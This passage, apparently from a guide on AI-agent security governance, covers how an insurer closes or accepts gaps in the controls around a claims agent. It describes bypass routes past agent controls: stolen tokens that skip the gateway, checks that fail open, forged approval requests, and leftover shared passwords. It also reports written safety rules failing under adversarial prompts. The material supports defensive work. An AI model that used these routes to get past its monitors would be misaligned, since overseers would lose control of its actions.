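Expected loss is more useful for ranking gaps further down the list, where no single event would threaten the company. If a plausible error in the estimates would reverse the order of two gaps there, the insurer should treat them as tied. It could then start with the gap that has more of the factors that raise priority, or the one that is cheaper to close.

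Before committing to this order, the team should spend a day checking the facts that most affect it. Payee changes rank first on the assumption that the import program accepts files of any size. If a test shows that it rejects files with more than 100 changes, the worst night would cost about £180,000 instead of £9 million, and the combination of policy reads and the script's connection would rank first.

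## Closing gaps and accepting the risk that remains

The insurer now has to decide whether to close each of the claims agent's four gaps, leave it open but limit the harm, or accept it as it stands. The remedies below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, and the stronger ones tend to disrupt more of the work that depends on the old system.

### Taking away the route

The surest remedy is to remove the agent's access. If the claims agent loses its permission to save files in the import folder, it can't change anyone's bank details through that folder, even if a fraudster has misled it. Clerks would then have to enter about 60 changes a month themselves. Removal fails if the agent has another way to get the same access, such as a working password in an old configuration file or membership of a staff group that can write to the folder. The insurer should then retry the original action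 to confirm that it no longer works.

Retiring the old service closes it to every agent, including those the insurer hasn't found, but also to every other program that relies on it. Before switching off the old payment interface, the insurer would have to move the nightly bill payments and the reporting tool. It could look for forgotten users by turning the interface off for an hour on a quiet day and waiting for complaints. Many retirements never finish, as with Microsoft's repeatedly postponed shutdown of password-only email logins. A partial retirement can be worse than none, because staff who think the interface is gone will stop monitoring it.

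A network block closes the agent's route to a service but leaves the service running for other programs. It needs no policy rule and doesn't interpret requests, so it is simple but crude. Cutting the agent's machine off from the internet stops harmless downloads along with harmful uploads, and it disconnects other programs on that machine. The agent may still reach the service through a helper program or a tool on another machine, and someone fixing an unrelated fault may reopen the connection.

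### Putting the rule in the service

If an agent must keep using a service, the best place for a rule is often the service itself, because every route to the service ends there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this for Kubernetes, which runs and manages programs across many computers. In one example, Kubernetes refuses an agent's request to delete a program or reduce its running copies to zero. The rule still applies if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. The design also puts a similar rule in the gateway, which has more information about the task and can refuse the request earlier.

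A new rule on a service can break other programs that depend on the behaviour it forbids. The rule can also fail to cover the requests it was written for. Podala Narasimha's sample rule applies only to logins in a group reserved for agents, but in the same design, agents do not connect directly to Kubernetes. Tool servers make the changes for them, using their own logins. The design calls for rules that match both kinds of login, but a company that copied only the sample would leave the normal route without the rule. Podala Narasimha reports no tests, which might have exposed this gap.

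The insurer would have a similar problem with its old payment interface. Several programs share one account there, so any rule the interface applied to the agent would also apply to the nightly bills.

### Proxies for services that nobody can change

A company that can't change an old service can put it behind a proxy, a program that checks requests for the service and forwards the ones it allows. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) discusses this for factory controllers, sensors and other connected equipment, which may run for decades and often can't host new security software. The paper starts from zero trust, in which systems authorise each request instead of trusting whatever is on the internal network.

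Lotto and colleagues warn that a proxy has only indirect evidence about the equipment behind it and enforces rules more coarsely than the equipment could. The proxy may be unable to interpret some operations, and it gives attackers a single valuable target. Where fine-grained control is impossible, they write, "the remaining coarse authority must be recorded as residual risk".

Suppose the old policy system uses one command, "amend policy", both to correct an address and to cancel a policy, and the proxy can't distinguish between the two. It can then only allow all amendments or refuse them all. If it allows them, the agent can still cancel policies, and the insurer needs to record that risk in its register.

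Most of this applies to offices too. Lotto and colleagues list nine difficulties in applying zero trust to connected equipment. Some also exist in ordinary business IT but are worse with connected equipment, and others arise from controlling a physical process. They place systems that nobody can modify partly in each group. An insurer's 1990s policy system and a factory controller may both lack a modern login, and trying to modify either could stop it working.

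Disconnecting a suspicious sensor on a power grid may leave operators unable to detect a fault and so cause physical harm. That risk doesn't carry over to an insurer's office, where a blocked request usually causes a delay, although the insurer should still count the customers waiting for their claims to be paid. The paper's warning about proxies rests on earlier research and reasoning. Its experiment simulated a power grid with falsified measurements, so it provides no evidence about how well a proxy would protect a claims system.

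A proxy achieves little if the old service still accepts direct connections, so the insurer has to block those at the same time. It also has to decide what to do with requests when the proxy is down. Refusing them is safer for changes to bank details, which can usually wait a day.

### Where to place a check

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a check that runs before an agent acts must do, and leaves others to build it. The table summarises the paper's comparison of four places to put this check. In "vendor integration", a supplier runs the agent and lets customers connect their own policy service to it.

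| Design | What the company must control | What it misses | How an action can bypass it | If the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Network | Direct web requests, database connections, local files, shell commands | Any route the network leaves open | Tool calls fail |
| Code library inside the agent | Agent's code | Tools that run outside the code the library covers, including tools added later | A bug or malicious code calls a tool directly | Configurable; Errico recommends refusing |
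| Kernel monitor | Host machine | The purpose of an action and the contents of encrypted traffic | An attack on the kernel, or running on another machine | Not specified |
| Vendor integration | Only the policy | Whatever the supplier's connection leaves out | The supplier lets actions run before the answer arrives | Configurable; the supplier must offer refusal |

The second column is the most useful for a company making a choice. An insurer that rents an agent from a supplier doesn't control the network, code or host, so it depends on what the supplier offers. If the supplier offers nothing, Errico recommends adding checks to the company's own systems that the agent calls.

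Errico rated how well each design resists bypass by judgement rather than measurement. The gateway's "high" rating depends on the network sending all tool traffic through it. The kernel monitor's rating is "very high", but the monitor that Toyoda and colleagues tested missed every tool call.

Errico also concludes that a kernel monitor alone can't meet the specification, because it can't determine whether an action fits the user's request. It can still enforce simple prohibitions, which would close two of the insurer's gaps. A kernel rule could stop the claims agent's programs from writing to the import folder or connecting to the internet, but it couldn't identify which changes of bank details are genuine.

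The specification's core requirements forbid any fail-open mode that bypasses policy, but its description of the code library allows one. The stricter reading would disqualify Oathpost, which fails open by default. The insurer should follow the stricter reading for payments and payee changes, because otherwise an outage would remove the check without stopping the agent.

AARM requires five possible answers to a request: allow, deny, change the request, ask a person, or defer. Deferring means holding the action until missing information arrives, and refusing it if a time limit passes first. This would suit a change of bank details that the garage has not yet confirmed. But a deferred action holds up anything that depends on it, and Errico acknowledges that too many required approvals make a system unusable.

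### Limiting the harm when a path stays open

A narrow, short-lived credential limits what an agent can do on an open path and for how long. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, which makes forgotten copies useless. Expiry can interrupt jobs that run longer than expected, and some old systems accept only a fixed password.

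Short credential lifetimes also do little to prevent quick mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would still have allowed it, but a token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked it. Limiting what a credential can do therefore usually matters more than shortening its lifetime. Podala Narasimha goes further and gives credentials only to the tool servers. The agent then can't leak a password or use it in a script, although it can still do harm through the tools.

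Another option is to make the effect reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can propose a change for a person to review and apply, and the system keeps the earlier version so that someone can restore it. This works well for settings and records, but it slows urgent work and can't undo a disclosure. A delay helps only if someone checks the change before the delay ends.

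The weakest remedy is to monitor the path and respond. Because this breaks nothing, companies may choose it for systems they are afraid to change, but the first harmful action takes effect before anyone reacts. It helps most against repeated mistakes. For example, an automatic cut-off could disable the claims agent after three payments to the same new account.

The response also has to work on the unchecked paths. Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed "kill switch" and argues that revoking the agent's identity is enough to stop it, because every action in the design passes through a check. The insurer can't rely on this argument, because after it revoked the claims agent's identity at the gateway, the agent would still have the shared password for the old policy system, and a file might already be waiting in the import folder. The insurer's shutdown procedure therefore needs a step for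 every unchecked path in the register.

A written instruction to the agent is too unreliable to count as a remedy. Microsoft tested agents that had only written safety rules and measured a policy violation rate of about 27% across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. Microsoft was promoting its own toolkit, and ordinary work would contain far fewer attacks, but a control that can fail this often under attack can't protect a list of 5,000 bank accounts.

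### The insurer's plan

The insurer chooses a different treatment for each gap:

| Gap | Treatment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payee changes | Proxy, with a clerk's approval for each change | A clerk may approve a false change |
| Old policy reads | Restricted read-only account for the agent | The agent can still read some customer details unchecked |
| Downloads | Block the script's internet connection | Price lists from outside may contain errors or planted instructions |
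| Payments | Accept, with a £10,000 limit and 24-hour recall | Wrong payments that nobody notices in time |

For payee changes, the insurer removes the agent's permission to write to the import folder and has it send changes to a proxy instead. The proxy accepts at most ten changes a day and shows each one to a clerk, who phones the garage on the number already on file. The proxy then writes the approved changes to the folder. No other program should have permission to write there, because it could alter the file between approval and the nightly import.

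The clerk also needs to see the real change. Errico cites research showing that attackers can forge approval requests, or show the approver one action while running another. The proxy should show the clerk the name and account number from the data it will import, not from the agent's summary. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to the exact request and makes it expire, so nobody can reuse it for a different request.

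Approval fatigue is a smaller danger here, since the clerk would handle only about three changes a day. But if checking a change takes as long as entering it by hand, the insurer should remove the agent's access instead.

The insurer replaces the shared account for policy records with one that only the agent uses. The new account can read policy terms and contact details but can't open medical reports or change anything. For suspicious equipment, Lotto and colleagues propose a similar "observation-only" mode, which keeps selected measurements visible but removes the power to issue commands. The register still lists the reads as "unchecked" because no policy check runs on them, but a misled agent can now do much less harm.

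Blocking the script's connection would also stop the agent from getting price lists for car parts, so a separate program with no access to customer data now downloads the lists into a folder the agent can read. The block removes the unchecked route for sending out customer records, but the agent can still email what it reads.

The gateway checks those emails but has no record of what the agent read on the old policy system, so a rule based on the agent's earlier actions wouldn't help. Microsoft's toolkit also couldn't have applied such a rule in April 2026, because it judged each call separately. The insurer therefore lets the agent email only the customer on the claim and the garages and solicitors already linked to it.

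The plan cuts the worst possible loss in one night from £9 million to £18,000, even if the clerk wrongly approves all ten changes and the insurer owes each payee £1,800. A manager who judged the plan by coverage would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing. The proxy adds 60 checked actions a month, which raises coverage by volume from 55,000 to 55,060 of 60,000 actions, or from 91.7% to 91.8%, and the read-only account doesn't raise it at all.

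### A complete risk-acceptance entry

The insurer leaves the payments gap open and records the decision like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | The claims agent can pay the wrong person or the wrong amount through the old payment interface without a policy check |
| Largest loss | £10,000 for one payment; £250,000 a day unless a manager releases more |
| Why it stays open | The gateway's payment tool needs a purchase order, which claims don't have. Adapting it would cost about £60,000. The estimated loss is £600 a month, with a plausible range of £200 to £1,800. The insurer plans to replace the interface in September 2027 |
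| Compensating controls | The bank refuses payments over £10,000 and holds the rest for 24 hours, not counting weekends. A clerk compares each day's payments with approved claims and recalls any that don't match. The agent has its own login |
| Evidence | The bank refused a test payment of £10,001 on 1 December 2026. Accounts recalled a £1 test payment 23 hours after the agent sent it. A clerk completed the comparison on all 21 working days in November |
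| Accountable owner | Finance director, signed 4 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 4 June 2027. If nobody renews the acceptance, the agent's login closes and clerks make the payments |
| Events that reopen it | A wrong payment leaves the bank; a clerk misses a daily comparison; the bank changes its limit or hold; the interface changes; the agent gets a new model, tool or login; payments exceed 600 in a month |

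The £60,000 would take more than eight years to recover at £600 a month, and almost three years at £1,800. It is therefore reasonable to wait for the new interface, unless the insurer repeatedly postpones the replacement. That possibility is one reason to set an expiry date before September.

Even with the £10,000 limit on each payment, the agent could pay out £250,000 in one day by making 25 payments. The daily comparison is the more important control because, without it, four days of losses could reach £1 million, the most the insurer has decided it could absorb.

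The weekend condition matters for the same reason. If the bank counted weekends, it would release Friday evening's payments on Saturday, before a clerk had looked at them. A recall test on a Tuesday wouldn't reveal this, so the insurer should run another on a Friday.

### Who may sign

The person who accepts a risk should be answerable for the loss and able to pay for a fix. This usually rules out a developer who wants the agent to go live and a security analyst who has no budget for replacing the payment interface. The analyst should check the evidence, and the finance director should decide whether to accept the risk.

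The authorisation step in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* similarly requires a senior official to decide whether the risk of operating a US government system is acceptable. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-6 Security Authorization*, which reproduces wording from a NIST control, describes these officials as people who oversee the budget or are responsible for the operations the system supports. They explicitly accept the risk to their own organisation, other organisations and individuals. A private insurer can copy this arrangement, but its director's signature doesn't release the company from its duties to a customer whose records leak.

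*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires financial companies in the EU to assign responsibility for accepting technology risks that exceed their tolerance. Each company decides which job title carries that authority. Companies must also keep an inventory of accepted residual risks, with a justification for each, and review it at least once a year. The review must cover any changes in the risk, the available remedies, and whether the original reasons for accepting it still apply.

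The regulation's preamble permits shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances, and companies must still hold someone accountable for their use. This is a good reason to give the claims agent its own login before the finance director signs.

Section 500.4 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires a financial company's chief information security officer to report in writing to the senior governing body at least once a year. The report could include accepted risks, but receiving it doesn't necessarily mean the board has accepted them.

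The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that companies state in their policies who owns the risks from agents. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays claims falls outside that advice, so the insurer should record why it chose to use one.

Whoever signs a risk acceptance should also see the total risk the company has already accepted. Five managers might each accept a possible loss of £250,000 from the same agent. Each loss would look affordable on its own, but the agent, if compromised, could cause all five at once, and the total of £1.25 million would exceed the insurer's limit.

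### How an acceptance goes out of date

A written risk acceptance can become wrong without being edited, because the agent may get a new tool or an existing tool may start doing more. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends out usage data, but whose description mentions only the file.

Podala Narasimha's gateway keeps a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines a tool whose description changes. This would catch a supplier who openly added refunds to a payment tool, but not the omission in the other example, where the description stays the same. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code to list its effects, but they have tried this on only one real tool server. Until suppliers provide such lists, the insurer should retest whenever a tool has a new version.

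Interface changes can be just as hard to notice. If the bank shortened its hold from 24 hours to two, ordinary payments would still arrive correctly, and the accounts team might learn of the change only when a recall failed.

Automatic renewal can keep access open after the acceptance has ended. Suppose the agent's login and the acceptance expire on the same day in June, but a maintenance program renews the login in May. The agent could then keep paying claims with nobody answerable for the risk. The insurer can prevent this by allowing renewal only while an acceptance is in force. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar weakness in agents that check a permission only once, at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an "allow" that is no longer valid.

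People also forget exceptions. An engineer might open the firewall for a weekend test and leave it open for two years. The European Commission's regulation requires security policies to include measures for recording exceptions, but recording an exception doesn't close it. Each exception should end automatically on a set date unless its owner renews it.

Ending access automatically can leave customers waiting for their money, so the insurer should warn the owner a month ahead and have clerks ready to take over. If an event reopens the acceptance, the agent should regain access only after a new decision. Lotto and colleagues take the same approach to restoring authority, and note that it may require new tests. A yearly review is too slow to catch most of these changes, since a supplier may update a tool every few weeks.

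### Strict controls and unapproved use

Most of these controls slow some work down, and staff may respond by using agents that the insurer doesn't know about. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services (AWS) report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Adam and colleagues likewise expect users to quickly disable blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access.

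Neither source measures how often this happens. AWS sells AI services and benefits when companies approve projects faster, and Adam and colleagues didn't test their expectation. Their expectation is still plausible, because many employees already hide their use of AI.

The risk that staff will work around a restriction depends on what the insurer restricts. Staff can't use a personal laptop to get around a strict control on the payee list. Blocking downloads is riskier because, if the agent can no longer get parts prices, a claims handler might paste a customer's repair estimate into a personal chatbot account, where the insurer has no checks. The replacement for the price lists has to work from the day the block starts.

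Faster reviews would also help. Markovic describes how Bradesco, a bank, sorts AI projects by whether they use personal data, run live and need a person to stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. The insurer could use a similar system to approve within a day any agent that only reads public price lists, and keep the slower review for agents that move money or handle medical records.

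AWS advises companies to start with human approval and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. This is sensible where people can correct a mistake, but a long run of correct payee changes is weak evidence that a rare failure won't redirect thousands of payments. The insurer should keep requiring the clerk's approval for payee changes, however well the agent performs, and relax approvals for work such as drafting letters.

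The insurer can also check whether its controls are pushing staff to use unregistered agents. It already scans for agents, so it can compare the number of unregistered ones in the claims department before and after the block. If the number rises, the insurer should ask staff what they can no longer do and provide an approved way to do it.
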